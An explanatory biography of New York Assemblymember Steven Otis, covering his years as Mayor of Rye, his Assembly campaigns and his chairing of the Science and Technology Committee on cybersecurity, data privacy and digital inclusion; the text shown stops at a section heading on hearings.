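# Steven Otis: from Mayor of Rye to chair of the New York Assembly's Science and Technology Committee

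## Senate aide and Mayor of Rye, 1980 to 2009

Steven Otis is a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly from suburban Westchester County, just north of New York City. He took office in January 2013 and since 2021 has chaired the Committee on Science and Technology, which handles many of the state's bills on artificial intelligence. Before winning the seat, he spent roughly three decades on the staff of the State Senate. For twelve of those years he was also Mayor of Rye, a small city on Long Island Sound.

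Otis worked for a New York state senator as both counsel and chief of staff. The Senate is the upper house of the state legislature and is smaller than the 150-member Assembly. Members of both houses serve two-year terms, and a bill must pass both before it goes to the governor. Staff do much of the work on a bill. A senator's counsel is a lawyer who drafts the senator's bills and checks other people's for problems. The chief of staff runs the office and deals with the agencies, mayors and school boards that want something from it.

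### The Senate years

Otis graduated from Hobart College in 1979, took a master's degree in public administration at New York University in 1982 and finished law school at Hofstra in 1984. He gave those dates in his entry for the League of Women Voters of Westchester's *2009 Voters Guide* (2009). He first worked in the Senate for Jeremy Weinstein, as a Senate Fellow and then as legislative director, according to the New York State Assembly's *Biography* of him. He then worked for Suzi Oppenheimer, a Westchester Democrat, as counsel and chief of staff until his own election in 2012.

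Accounts differ on when Otis began working for Oppenheimer. *Otis Easily Wins Reelection to State Assembly Over Manger*, The Rye Record's report on the 2024 election, gives 1980, which looks five years too early. Otis dated the job from 1985 in the 2009 guide, and The Rye Record's coverage of his first Assembly campaign in 2012 gave him 27 years with Oppenheimer, which also implies a 1985 start. The 1980 date probably comes from his total time in state government, which he claimed was 29 years in 2009 and which has to include his work for Weinstein. If those 29 years were unbroken, he started in the Senate about a year after college and earned both graduate degrees while working there.

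Before he became mayor, Otis chaired Rye's Conservation Commission, a volunteer body concerned with the city's environment. He says he also helped set up the city's recycling in the 1980s. He was later vice chair of the county's Environmental Management Council and of an intermunicipal council for the Long Island Sound watershed, and he has sat for more than 30 years on the board of the statewide association of conservation commissions.

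### How Rye governs itself

The City of Rye had about 15,000 residents on six square miles when Otis was mayor. It is separate from the neighbouring Town of Rye, which has its own elected officials. Under the city's council-manager government, a mayor and six council members set policy, adopt the budget and hire a salaried professional manager to run the departments. The mayor and council members serve four-year terms without pay. In *State of the City Address*, his first speech as Otis's successor, French (2010) counted more than 100 other volunteers on the city's boards and commissions.

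Otis served three terms as mayor of Rye, from January 1998 to the end of 2009, and worked for Oppenheimer throughout. His official biography calls him the longest-serving mayor in the city's history. Being an unpaid mayor is hard to combine with a career. Douglas French, a Thomson Reuters executive, gave up the post after one term. He explained in the Daily Voice's *Rye Mayor Douglas French Will Not Seek Re-Election* that his job took him in and out of New York City for 12 to 13 hours a day and that he also traveled for business.

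The arrangement also affects how much credit or blame a mayor can fairly take. Otis had one vote in seven and ran no departments. When his campaigns credited him with a park or a firehouse, the council had approved it and the manager's staff had done most of the work. The same applies to his opponents' complaints about taxes. A mayor in this position can personally contribute persuasion and time spent asking other governments for money. Otis made his work seeking money his main argument for re-election. In 2009 his campaign said he had led the effort to bring in more than $20 million of public and private funds for Rye projects. Over twelve years that is about $1.7 million a year, a useful sum for a city whose annual budget was around $28 million in 2007.

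### The 2007 flood and the Bowman Avenue dam

Flooding was the largest problem of his mayoralty. Blind Brook runs through Rye to the Sound, and most of the city lies at the bottom of its watershed, which extends north almost to the county airport and includes land in Rye Brook and Harrison. Much of the water that floods Rye therefore falls on other municipalities first. The City of Rye's *Hazard Mitigation Plan* (2007) covered 23 possible hazards, from hurricanes to terrorism, and reported that an earlier state analysis had placed only flooding in the top category.

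The plan is dated April 2007. On April 15, the second major storm in about six weeks left some homes with more than five feet of water in them. It caused about $80 million in damage, nearly three times the city government's annual spending. Buying out the houses at risk was also unrealistic because the median sale price of a Rye home had been $1.165 million in 2006. The plan itself noted that such prices made buying land expensive.

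According to *Rye Democrats Announce a Bi-Partisan Slate for November* (2009), the announcement of Otis's re-election ticket, he lobbied Westchester County to set up a fund for local flood projects and became a founding member of the county's flood committee. By his account, the county committed $50 million over five years. Twelve communities applied in 2009 and four won grants, including Rye, which received $1.1 million towards a sluice gate at the Bowman Avenue dam on Blind Brook (Otis gave the figure as $1.2 million elsewhere). A sluice gate is a movable barrier that lets operators hold storm water behind a dam and release it gradually, which lowers the peak of the flood downstream.

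In smaller projects, the city rebuilt the brook wall at Elm Place with more than $1 million of outside funds and dredged Milton Harbor at the mouth of the brook with some help from the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

It is difficult to judge how far Otis was responsible for the county fund. The claim comes from his own campaign, and other mayors presumably pressed the county too, since the flood led to twelve applications. The grant is a clearer achievement because Rye had to compete for it. His campaign argued, plausibly, that the city could not have won it without the engineering studies it had already paid for, which opponents were attacking as consultants' fees.

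The flood work was slow, and more than two years after the flood the sluice gate had not been built. Otis gave the city a B+ for its flood work, saying that Rye was ahead of most flooded communities and that other governments controlled the permits. He conceded that the next round of projects would cost more and depend more heavily on the upstream towns. French said when he took over in January 2010 that experts and residents still disagreed about what to do, or whether to do anything. He asked for a recommended plan by 16 April, which he gave as the third anniversary of the flood.

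During the campaign, Otis's side had insisted that Rye already had a flood plan. The 2007 document did set out strategies, and the city had designs for particular works. But three years on, the city lacked agreement about the larger and more expensive steps.

### Lawsuits, land and a tunnel

Otis listed defending Rye against outsiders among his main contributions as mayor, and the case he mentioned most was a $50 million lawsuit that Home Depot, the home-improvement chain, had brought against the city before he took office. His campaign credited him with leading the defence, and Otis described a seven-year legal strategy that ended in a win for the city. This spared Rye a claim larger than its annual budget. We can't tell from the win how much the defence cost, and legal spending became a separate election issue.

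French's side criticised the city's litigation bills. Otis, Ball and colleagues replied in *The Last Word*, their closing statement to voters, that these costs were under budget for 2009 and that they had asked their opponents in debates which lawsuits the city should stop defending. They also argued that some of the money went on resisting building or drainage decisions by neighbouring communities that would send more water down Blind Brook or Beaver Swamp Brook. That is a reasonable legal expense for a city at the bottom of a watershed. But once in office, French proposed fairly modest changes that did not require the city to give up any suit. He wanted the council to receive cost estimates before and after legal action, a volunteer committee to advise on cases, and a review of how the law department worked.

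Under Otis, the city acquired Rye Nursery, which became playing fields, and the Bird Homestead, a historic property on Milton Road. Otis said he had secured $1 million in grants for the Homestead, and according to the campaign's announcement, the purchase used outside grants and private donations but no city tax money. He also claimed a part in the city's acquisition of the Rye Meeting House and in keeping developers off the Jay property, the childhood home of John Jay, first Chief Justice of the United States. He persuaded the New York State Thruway Authority to lease Rye a parcel, with which the city was to go from six playing fields to ten.

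Volunteers shared in this work. The Rye Nature Center faced closure in 2002 and survived through an agreement between the city and a friends' group. The 2009 announcement lists the rescue among Otis's successes but also credits Joe Murphy, a board member of the group and one of Otis's running mates, with holding the agreement together.

Otis pointed to the restoration of the pavilions at Rye Town Park, which the city shares with the town, through a partnership with private donors. Bill Villanova, the Republican who ran against him for the Assembly in 2012, answered that the park had lost an average of $217,000 a year during Otis's twelve years, and that the city's share came to $1.25 million. The annual loss is Villanova's figure, but the city's share is roughly consistent with it. The losses would total $2.6 million over twelve years, and according to French the city was responsible for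 half of the operating budget. French also said the city had only a third of the votes on how the park was run, which helps Otis's case.

Otis also led opposition in Westchester to a proposed highway tunnel under Long Island Sound. It would have carried traffic from the Long Island Expressway to Rye, where two interstate highways already meet. The city had earlier campaigned against a bridge from Rye to Oyster Bay, in the 1960s and early 1970s. The tunnel has not been built, but a project of that size faces many other obstacles, so Otis's opposition may not have been the deciding factor.

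In 2008 the city put the Boston Post Road on a "road diet", a redesign meant to calm traffic, and made changes around the schools. Otis had set up a Traffic and Transportation Committee to turn residents' complaints into such projects. French kept the committee and thought it had a great deal left to do. He told residents in 2010 that nobody could walk, jog or cycle across Rye without some risk.

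### The argument over taxes and debt

Otis gave his own administration an A for fiscal responsibility. He cited the city's Aaa credit rating, the highest Moody's gives, which lets a government borrow cheaply. He said Rye's municipal property tax was among the lowest in Westchester and made up only 16 percent of a resident's total property tax bill, with the rest going to schools and the county. He had also found other sources of revenue, notably a hotel tax, which he described as the first municipal one in Westchester to get state approval.

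As revenues tied to the economy fell during the recession, the council created a Recession Task Force and adopted a 2009 budget smaller than the one for 2008. Otis put the reduction at $1.1 million in an interview, while his slate put it at $1.4 million in its closing statement. On either figure, the budget fell by only a few percent. The slate also said the city had cut almost $1 million from spending during 2008 and a further $800,000 during 2009.

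French looked at a longer period. He said the city's annual running costs had risen from $17 million to more than $34 million in ten years, or 10 percent a year, while inflation ran at 2 to 3 percent. His figures actually show growth of about 7 percent a year, because each year's increase builds on the last. That is still far above inflation, which at 3 percent a year would have raised $17 million to about $23 million.

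The hazard plan provides a partial check, putting the city's annual budget at $28 million. That is well below the $34 million of two years later, especially given the cut in between, so the two figures may cover different accounts. Even the lower figure supports French's general point. If his starting figure of $17 million is right, spending grew more than 6 percent a year up to 2007.

Villanova returned to the subject in 2012 with sharper charges, saying that taxes had risen eleven times in a row under Otis and that city debt had grown from $2.5 million to $20 million. The Rye Record printed these as his claims. Villanova was an opponent, and he had his own record as deputy supervisor of the Town of Rye to promote. Neither the hazard plan nor French's address includes the series of tax rates or the debt total needed to confirm or refute his claims. French did list one large obligation he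 had inherited, a $5 million balloon payment (a lump sum due at the end of a loan) on a property at 1037 Boston Post Road. When he left office in 2013, he recalled that debt in an interview with Robin Jovanovich, along with shrinking revenue and the city's inability to borrow without a public bond.

Both sides could be right in much of this dispute, because one is describing levels and the other changes. A city can have one of the lowest municipal taxes in an expensive county and still raise it eleven times. It can triple its debt or more and keep an Aaa rating if its residents are rich enough; $20 million would have been about $1,300 per person in a city where the average household income had passed $110,000 by 2000. The smaller 2009 budget doesn't disprove a tax increase that year, because property tax may have to rise when other revenue falls faster than spending. But Otis can't easily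 claim that the city's costs were flat for most of his time in office. French warned that property tax bills would double in ten years, but the city never controlled most of that bill. If only the municipal share had doubled, a resident's total would have gone up by 16 percent.

### Defeat in 2009

Otis ran for a fourth term in November 2009. His three council candidates were Andy Ball, a sitting councilman registered as an independent; Myles Lavelle, a registered Republican; and Murphy, a Democrat. He presented the mix as proof that Rye should make decisions on merit rather than by party. French, who had chaired the city's Recreation Commission, ran with Richard Filippi, Peter Jovanovich and Suzanna Keith. French had the Republican and Conservative ballot lines, while Otis had the Democratic and Working Families lines and won the Independence line in a primary.

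In his statement to the League of Women Voters of Westchester, Otis cited his 29 years of government experience "delivering results others cannot" and his success with outside funding. In his own statement, French said the city needed an immediate change of financial direction and offered the discipline of a business executive. Elsewhere French criticized turnover among the city's senior managers and the neglect of capital projects. He said twelve years under one mayor were enough, and that a fourth term would make it sixteen. He also argued that voters had not had a proper choice of council since 2003, because one party had split its vote in 2005 and the parties had merged their tickets in 2007.

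Otis's slate replied that French was proposing things the city already did, such as ranking its capital projects and reviewing the budget during the year. The Journal News, the county's daily newspaper, endorsed Otis and Ball. The slate's argument was a respectable one for an incumbent, but it depended on voters being content with how things were going during a recession, with the flood works unfinished.

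The Rye Record's later coverage of the council shows that French beat Otis and that all three of his running mates won seats. Only three council seats were on the ballot, so Ball lost too. On election night, Sears's *French Leads Otis in Early Results* reported only one district, which French led by 226 votes to 136, or 62 percent to 38. Tom McDermott reported 4,287 votes in the next mayoral race, in 2013, and a turnout 12 percent higher than in 2009, which implies that about 3,800 people voted when Otis lost. The early district was therefore less than a tenth of the total, too little to establish French's citywide margin.

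Otis left City Hall at the end of the year but kept his job with Oppenheimer until she retired in 2012.

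## Election to the Assembly and work on local issues, 2012 to 2026

When Oppenheimer retired from the State Senate in 2012, George Latimer, the Democrat who represented the 91st Assembly district, ran for her seat. Otis entered the race for Latimer's seat in March. The district runs along Long Island Sound and includes Rye, where voters had removed Otis as mayor three years earlier, as well as Larchmont, Mamaroneck, Port Chester, Rye Brook and part of New Rochelle.

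His Republican opponent was Bill Villanova, a 42-year-old funeral home manager who told voters that the district needed "a fresh mind", while Otis, 55, offered long experience in government. At a League of Women Voters forum, Jon Craig reported, Villanova said that Otis was running only because his boss had chosen not to, and that his years as a state employee made him part of the problem in Albany, the state capital. A resident pressed Otis on why Rye had paid $6.2 million for 1037 Boston Post Road, which the resident said had been appraised at $4.5 million. Otis answered that the price "met the appraisals" but did not explain the difference.

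The candidates were closer on policy than this suggests. Both blamed high property taxes on unfunded mandates, which are duties the state gives local governments without the money to carry them out. Otis wanted to phase out the counties' share of the costs of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and to cap what local districts pay for pensions and special education.

Otis and Villanova disagreed over labor contracts. Under a state law called the Triborough Amendment, the terms of an expired public employees' contract stay in force until the two sides agree on a new one. Villanova wanted to change this. Otis said that letting every obligation lapse would be "poison for labor negotiations". According to The Rye Record, Villanova also wanted term limits and fewer legislative staff (Otis was a career staff member), and he opposed pay raises for legislators and their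 $165 daily stipend for meals and lodging.

Otis won by 25,905 votes to 15,397, or 63 percent to 37. New York lets several parties nominate the same candidate and adds the votes together, but Otis's 24,315 votes on the Democratic line alone would have beaten Villanova. Latimer also won and took over Oppenheimer's seat.

### State money for water and sewers

Otis has spent much of his time in the Assembly getting other governments to pay for local projects, an approach he had promoted as mayor. The main result is the Water Infrastructure Improvement Act of 2015, which provides state grants for drinking-water and sewer projects.

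Each year, local governments can apply for state grants for projects such as a new water main or repairs to a treatment plant. The Environmental Facilities Corporation, a state body that finances water projects, scores the applications and awards the grants. A related program, the Intermunicipal Grants, supports projects that local governments undertake together. Together, the two programs offered $425 million in the 2026 round. A grant covers part of a project's cost and does not have to be repaid. The town pays the rest, and can borrow for it from a state revolving fund, which relends what earlier borrowers repay.

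In Port Chester, for example, an 18-inch sewer pipe under Boston Post Road is too small and discharges sewage during storms. The village will replace it with a 36-inch pipe, which has four times the cross-section. The state is contributing $10 million as part of a wider set of grants that also covered stream restoration. Without a grant, local taxpayers would pay most of a bill like that.

In *Legislative Update December 2025*, a newsletter to constituents, Otis wrote that he and John McDonald, an Assembly Democrat from Cohoes, near Albany, initiated the program and organize the Assembly's yearly push for its funding. The Rye Record credited him with a major role in enacting the law. Otis has sometimes said that he started the program and sometimes that he helped start it. The second description is safer, since the Senate and the governor also had to agree.

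Since 2015 he has held a yearly workshop for Westchester officials, timed for the opening of the program's application round, where agency staff explain what money is available and answer questions. His office also helps towns find suitable programs and raise their application scores. A small village may have nobody who does this full time, so the help could well determine whether it applies at all.

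The program's totals come from Otis's office. He put the grants at almost $1.2 billion by May 2020 and at over $2.5 billion in MyRye.com's *Q&A with State Assembly Candidate Steve Otis* (2024). *Legislative Update Fall 2026* reports $3.4 billion for more than 1,200 projects, an average of about $2.8 million each. Westchester had received $132 million for 53 projects, just under 4 percent of the money for a county with about 5 percent of the state's people, so the program has not obviously favored his home county. The Westchester figures are the same as in the December 2025 newsletter, although the statewide total rose by several hundred million dollars, so either the county won nothing in between or the office had not updated its count.

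Since 2017 the state has budgeted $500 million a year for clean water, most of it for these two grant programs. The 2026-27 budget raised the amount to $525 million. That 5 percent increase is much less than inflation since 2017, so the allocation buys less than it did then. Otis presents the funding as a success, and keeping it in nine successive budgets probably took persistent lobbying.

Flood control has separate funding. According to his New York State Assembly biography, Otis proposed the $250 million stormwater grant program that became part of the environmental bond issue voters approved in 2022. In 2025, eighteen years after the 2007 flood, the state announced $21 million from the same bond issue for three projects on Blind Brook. The money will help replace two bridges in the city and uncover a buried branch of the brook upstream in Rye Brook, giving flood water more room. The sum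 is about nineteen times the grant that Rye won for its sluice gate under Otis, and some of it will fund upstream work that the city could not do by itself.

### Other laws and local causes

Many of Otis's other laws address a single narrow problem. Lulu and Leo's Law (2018) made it a crime to misrepresent a caregiver's qualifications. It is named after two children murdered in 2012 by their nanny, who had no previous childcare experience. Before the law, applicants for caregiving jobs had no legal duty to give accurate credentials or references. Another law, in force since July 2016, requires medical examiners to report unidentified remains to a federal database of missing persons. Otis's office says it led to the identification of a missing New Yorker within a month.

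He also wrote laws against pointing lasers at aircraft cockpits and on securing soccer goals that might fall on players. In 2023 the governor signed his bill to improve access to defibrillators in youth sports and his "living shorelines" bill, which gives priority to natural defenses in coastal projects. Otis told voters in 2020 that he had passed 13 of his 14 bills the year before, and called it rare for a legislator to pass most of the bills he sponsors. His choice of bills may explain some of that record, since few people would oppose a measure such as securing soccer goals.

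His law on emergency medical services is more ambitious. Some places in New York run their own ambulance service or share one with their neighbors, and others rely on nonprofits, private contractors or special districts. Otis and Shelley Mayer, a Democratic state senator from Westchester, sponsored a 2025 law that requires a plan for each county, and the legislature amended it in 2026. Counties, cities, towns and villages decide as equal partners how each area should provide the service, what further changes in state law it needs and how to pay for any gaps. The state health department has issued guidance, and Otis wants to use the results in the 2027 session. Whether ambulances arrive sooner will depend on what the legislature does with the plans and, above all, on money.

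Otis has also continued to criticize mandates, as he did in 2012. In 2026 the legislature delayed a requirement that school districts buy only electric buses when they replace old ones. Otis argued that buses and charging equipment were in short supply and that the state should bear the cost. That year Governor Kathy Hochul also proposed exempting some housing projects from the state's environmental review law. Otis says he added language confirming that a municipality can still demand reports on particular local concerns, such as traffic or contamination. A town could use this provision to get information it needs or to slow a project down.

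In 2025 he joined other Westchester Assembly members in opposing rate increases by Con Edison, the local utility. Con Edison had asked for 13.4 percent more for electricity. A proposed settlement reduced this to 2.8 percent a year for three years, or about 8.6 percent in total. Otis called the settlement a vast improvement that still did not go far enough. Forty local governments had filed their own objection, so the legislators share credit for the reduction.

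### The Rye Country Day School land

In 2017 Otis wrote a bill to allow the sale of public land to Rye Country Day School, a private school in the city. The mayors of Rye and Port Chester asked Governor Andrew Cuomo, who could veto the bill, to intervene against the sale.

Port Chester had its own interest in acquiring the property. A sale would end any chance of Rye controlling the land, and the city's residents could use the fields only as far as the terms of the sale allowed. Otis revised the bill in 2019, but Rye's new mayor objected to the revised terms and also appealed to Cuomo. Their disagreement became public that December.

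Otis defended the outcome during his 2020 campaign. He said he had saved property of the Thruway Authority, which runs the state's main toll highway, for recreation, completing a 30-year community effort to find land for youth sports. This was very likely the parcel he had arranged for Rye to lease when he was mayor, since both were Thruway land that people in Rye wanted for playing fields.

The school did get the land, and in August 2025 Camille Botello reported in The Rye Record that Rye Country Day planned to turn the "former Thruway property" into a large sports complex as part of an overhaul of its campus. Otis can fairly say that the land will be used for sports rather than other development. But the city had wanted public fields, and the complex will belong to a private school. How good the deal was for other Rye families depends on how often they can use the complex.

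### The Majority Conference and the 2020 primary

Otis had meanwhile moved up among the Assembly's Democrats. He chaired a legislative commission on solid waste, and by 2020 he sat on six committees, including those on education, local governments and environmental conservation. In January 2020 Speaker Carl Heastie, who leads the Assembly, listed him as chair of the Majority Conference (New York State Assembly, *Speaker Heastie Announces Leadership Positions and Committee Chairs for 2020 Legislative Session*, 2020). All the Democratic members meet privately in this conference to discuss bills and agree on positions. Democrats hold a large majority, so a bill they don't support there has little chance on the floor. The post gave Otis a part in discussions on every subject but, unlike the chair of a standing committee, he had no bills of his own to oversee.

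Five months later he nearly lost his seat in the June 23 primary to Meg Cameron, who chaired the Democratic committee in the City of Rye. Otis campaigned on his effectiveness rather than on policy differences, citing the water grants and the number of bills he had passed. Heastie endorsed him, and Otis said that every organization that had endorsed a candidate in the race had chosen him. His list of supporters also included the mayor or supervisor of every municipality in the district except the City of Rye.

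Otis won by 84 votes, 5,804 to 5,720, and the result was not reported until mid-July. With a margin that small, any local grievance could have made the difference, including the previous winter's land dispute. The close result shows that endorsements from officeholders mattered less to Democratic voters than Otis might have expected. His relations with the city had apparently improved by 2024, when he listed Rye's mayor, Josh Cohn, among his endorsements in the *Q&A with State Assembly Candidate Steve Otis*.

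### General elections since 2012

The primary was Otis's only serious challenge between 2012 and 2024, because Republicans ran no candidate against him in five general elections in a row.

| Election | Votes for Otis | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 25,905 | Bill Villanova, 15,397 |
| 2014 | 17,161 | None |
| 2016 | 34,749 | None |
| 2018 | 30,858 | None |
| 2020 primary | 5,804 | Meg Cameron, 5,720 |
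| 2020 | 40,821 | None |
| 2022 | 26,877 | None |
| 2024 | 35,097 | Katie Manger, 17,333 |

His vote totals in the years he ran unopposed mostly follow turnout and are weak evidence of his popularity. He received his highest total in November 2020, a presidential election, less than five months after he almost lost the nomination.

After a run of unopposed elections, Otis faced Katie Manger, a lawyer and vice chairwoman of the Rye Republican Committee, in 2024. He named flood control as his first priority and declined to comment on Manger, saying he knew very little about her. On election night The Rye Record reported an unofficial 61 to 39 percent win for Otis, presumably from a partial count. He won 67 to 33 percent in the certified totals, slightly better than his result against Villanova. It was his seventh general election win for the seat.

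Candidate filings in April 2026 listed Otis on the Democratic and Working Families lines again, with no opponent. On election day that November, voting machines in Westchester could not read about 180,000 ballots, and the county certified its results weeks later, according to News 12 Westchester's *Democrats sweep Westchester County legislature after election results certified* (2026). That report covers closer local races and gives no vote total for his race. But unless an independent candidate entered late, Otis could have lost only to a write-in candidate, and no general election for his seat since 2012 has produced more than 166 write-in votes. He has therefore almost certainly won an eighth term. His seventh ends on January 1, 2027, according to Ballotpedia's *Steven Otis*.

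## The new Science and Technology Committee and its first chair, from 2021

In January 2021 Otis left the chair of the Majority Conference to become the first chair of the Assembly's Committee on Science and Technology. Speaker Heastie named him before the committee formally existed. *Speaker Heastie Announces Leadership Positions and Committee Chairs for 2021 Legislative Session* (2021), a copy of the appointments list from the lobbying firm Ostroff Associates, has a footnote reading "Committee to be established". The Assembly then adopted a resolution by Vivian Cook, a senior Democrat, that added the committee to its rules, along with a new committee on people with disabilities.

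Until then the legislature had relied on a Legislative Commission on Science and Technology, with ten members drawn from both houses and a board of six outside advisers. The New York State Senate's *Legislative commission on science and technology*, the text of the statute, charged it with studying new technology and warning legislators of its likely effects. The commission could review a bill if a committee chair asked, but unlike a standing committee, it did not vote on whether the bill went forward. The statute's examples of difficult subjects include radioactive waste and pesticides, which suggests that the arrangement was old. Latrice Walker, a Democratic Assembly member, was the commission's last chair before the change.

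In a 2025 interview with City & State, *Working to connect New Yorkers and improve local governance*, Otis said he had argued for giving science and technology a full committee. This is his own account, but Heastie's choice of him as chair is consistent with it.

### What a committee chair can do

The speaker refers each new Assembly bill to a standing committee according to its subject. If the chair puts the bill on the agenda, it needs the votes of a majority of all the committee's members to advance. Science and Technology has nine members, so a bill needs five votes. Only two of the 39 committees listed in the New York State Assembly's *Rules of the Assembly* are smaller.

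Many bills then need a second committee's approval. A bill that creates or changes a penalty goes to Codes, and one that costs the state or local governments money goes to Ways and Means. In the last weeks of the session, bills must also pass through the Rules Committee. A bill then needs 76 votes on the Assembly floor. The Senate must pass the same text, and the governor can sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature.

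A chair's main power is to leave a bill off the agenda. Kellogg (2011) explained in *The New York State Legislature* that no general deadline forces a chair to act and that most bills never get out of committee. Legislators introduced 19,105 bills in 2000, and fewer than 7 percent became law. A chair can also ask a sponsor for changes before scheduling a vote, and committee members usually follow the chair's recommendation.

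Sponsors have two ways to seek action on a bill when a chair is reluctant. Each member can demand committee votes on up to four bills a year, but the committee can then vote to hold a bill for further study. A sponsor who has made such a demand can also ask the full Assembly to take the bill from the committee, which requires a majority of all members. According to Kellogg, forced committee votes rarely succeed.

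The speaker has more control than any chair. Under the New York State Assembly's *Rules of the Assembly of the State of New York 2025-2026* (2026), the speaker appoints committee chairs and members and chairs the Rules Committee. Otis can stop many technology bills, at least for a year, but he can't get one passed without Heastie's support. He has some influence at the next stage as one of the 35 members of the Ways and Means Committee.

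It is hard to tell how Otis has used his power to hold bills back. Committees are supposed to report on their work to the speaker every December, but the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Reports* page has 2025 reports from 22 committees and none from Science and Technology. Reports from Health and Labor are missing too.

### One bill's route, 2022 to 2025

Otis's bill on the security of office devices shows how these steps work. It required state agencies to buy only computers, phones, printers and similar equipment that met the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework, a guide to managing the risk of cyberattacks. Security matters even for a printer, because an attacker who gets into one may be able to reach the rest of the office network.

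Otis first introduced the bill in 2022, according to the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A9951A* (2022), and soon amended it to add mobile phones. It stalled in the Ways and Means Committee and expired at the end of that two-year legislative term. Most of the later dates come from Open States' *A 2833* (2023), a record of the bill's second version.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 19, 2022 | Otis introduces the first version |
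| January 27, 2023 | Otis introduces the bill again, and it goes to his committee |
| May 23, 2023 | Science and Technology sends it to Ways and Means |
| June 6, 2023 | The Senate passes its own version |
| June 7, 2023 | Ways and Means sends Otis's bill to Rules |
| January 3, 2024 | After no Assembly vote in 2023, the bill goes back to Ways and Means |
| May 28, 2024 | Ways and Means sends it to Rules again |
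| May 30, 2024 | The Assembly passes it |
| June 3, 2024 | The Senate substitutes Otis's bill for its own and passes it |
| December 12, 2024 | The legislature delivers it to Governor Hochul |
| December 21, 2024 | Hochul signs it |
| February 14, 2025 | Hochul signs a follow-up law changing it |

The bill took 32 months to go from its first introduction to Hochul's signature, although its sponsor chaired the first committee that had to approve it. In 2023 that committee took less than four months. The longer delays came in the Ways and Means and Rules committees, and then between the final vote and the bill's delivery to the governor. That last delay is normal in Albany, where the two houses hold passed bills and send them to the governor in batches.

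Some bills move much faster. A 2024 bill extending the life of a state information technology innovation center also went through Otis's committee and became law a month after it was introduced.

Otis also sponsored the follow-up law of February 2025. It was a chapter amendment, a law that changes a newly signed one, usually on terms the governor and sponsors agreed on before the signing. PRIA's *Relates to procurement requirements for end point device security* (2025) records it as Chapter 12 of 2025, the twelfth bill to become law that year. The original text required devices to "meet" the framework. Under the amended version, as summarized in BillTrack50's *New York Assembly Science and Technology Committee*, purchases should be consistent with any relevant standards or guidance developed as part of the framework. The new wording is weaker and leaves agencies to judge what is relevant.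 It is also more practical, since the framework describes how an organization should manage risk and does not provide a pass-or-fail test for individual devices such as printers.

### Cybersecurity and data privacy

Otis says the committee's main subjects are cybersecurity, data privacy and artificial intelligence, and calls the three "intertwined". The theft of a customer database, for instance, is a security failure that harms people's privacy. The committee was already dealing with cybersecurity and data privacy when its AI work began to draw more attention in 2023.

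Otis told City & State that the committee had worked on several cybersecurity bills that became law, including one "a few years ago" to protect critical infrastructure, such as power plants and pipelines. He did not name that law, and two fit the description.

A 2022 law requires utilities to plan for cyberattacks in their yearly emergency plans, as they do for storms. It also gives the Public Service Commission, which regulates them, stronger powers to audit their security, according to T&D World's *New York Adopts Law Protecting Power Grid from Cyber Attacks*. Otis's committee deserves little credit for the law. Michael Cusick, then chair of the Energy Committee, was the main sponsor, and LegiScan's *NY A03904* shows that the bill went through Energy and then Ways and Means.

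The other candidate is a law that Hochul signed in September 2023. It covers a wider range of sites, including power plants, stores of hazardous substances, fuel pipelines and commercial aviation, according to LegiScan's *NY A07364* (2023). It matches Otis's description better because it deals with critical infrastructure generally.

The committee approved another infrastructure bill, the Critical Infrastructure Standards and Procedures Act, in May 2023, on the same day as Otis's device bill. The infrastructure bill got no further in that legislature. It was back before the committee in 2025 and has not become law.

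The clearest result on data privacy is a December 2024 law that gives businesses 30 days to notify people of a data breach and adds the state's Department of Financial Services to the agencies they must tell. Prompt notice lets people change passwords or watch their bank accounts, and a fixed deadline makes it easier to show that a company was late. The bill Hochul signed came from the Senate, which had also passed it in 2023. LegiPlex's *Assembly Science and Technology Committee Bills & Legislation* lists it among the bills that went through Otis's committee, so his part was to let it advance rather than to write it.

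The same list includes two 2024 bills about children online, one restricting the collection of their personal data and the other restricting "addictive feeds" on social media. In 2025 the committee had broader proposals before it, including general privacy rights for consumers and limits on the use of location data. These would affect many more businesses than a notice deadline does and are likely to meet more resistance.

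### Help for local governments under attack

In September 2022 hackers attacked the computer systems of Suffolk County, on Long Island. They disabled services for weeks and exposed the personal information of hundreds of thousands of people. The recovery is believed to have cost more than $25 million. Small towns and school districts hold sensitive records too, often with far fewer technical staff.

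Hochul published the state's first comprehensive cybersecurity strategy in August 2023. Weinick (2023) summarized its aims in *New York's Latest Cybersecurity Commitment* as updating government networks, strengthening county defenses and regulating critical infrastructure. Otis says his committee supported the goal of giving more state help to other governments. By his account, the state has since extended its guidance, training and emergency response from counties and major cities to smaller municipalities and school districts.

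He also supported requiring local governments to report cyberattacks. Hochul first proposed the requirement in her 2025 budget, and Otis correctly predicted that it might pass as a separate bill. She signed that bill on June 27, 2025. State Senator Monica Martinez sponsored it, and Route Fifty's *New York cyber law strengths local reporting requirements* (2025) lists Otis as a co-sponsor.

Municipalities and public authorities now have 72 hours to report a cyberattack to the state's homeland security division, according to the New York State Senate's *New York Upgrades Its Firewall Against Cyberattacks*. If they pay a ransom, they must report it within 24 hours and explain it within 30 days. Government employees must take cybersecurity training every year. The state runs an online portal for the reports and a hotline for governments that need immediate help.

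Otis has long criticized unfunded mandates, and this law adds some. But reporting an attack costs little compared with recovering from one, and early reports let the state warn other towns while an attack is spreading. The reports are exempt from the state's Freedom of Information Law, which keeps details of weak systems from attackers but also makes it harder for the public to find out how often a town has been attacked or whether it responded well.

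### Digital inclusion

When City & State asked for his main technology priorities in 2025, Otis began with digital inclusion, meaning programs that give people an internet connection, a device and training in how to use it. He has pursued this since the committee's first year. The state included his proposal for a grant program in its 2021-22 and 2022-23 budgets, according to his Assembly biography.

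The training and devices matter because broadband access does not help someone who has no computer or has never used one. Otis said nearly all the federal broadband money reaching New York had gone into building networks. The programs he supports often serve older people, disadvantaged students and people recently released from prison, teaching skills such as looking for work and arranging health care online.

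New York expected federal money for this work under the Digital Equity Act. The state's broadband office, ConnectALL, spent about three years preparing a plan with the organizations that run the programs, and had invited applications for grants. In 2025 President Trump ended the federal program and froze money that the government had already allocated. The administration called such programs discriminatory. Otis answered in his December 2025 newsletter that they serve people who lack skills, devices or a connection.

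Hochul replaced part of the lost money with $7.4 million of state funds, which Otis called an extraordinary step. The money allowed some grants to go ahead, but it comes to less than 40 cents per New Yorker, and the state's yearly clean-water allocation is about 70 times as large. Otis has helped make water grants a regular part of the budget but has not yet done the same for digital inclusion, where funding is still decided from year to year.

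### Hearings on charging and cryptocurrency

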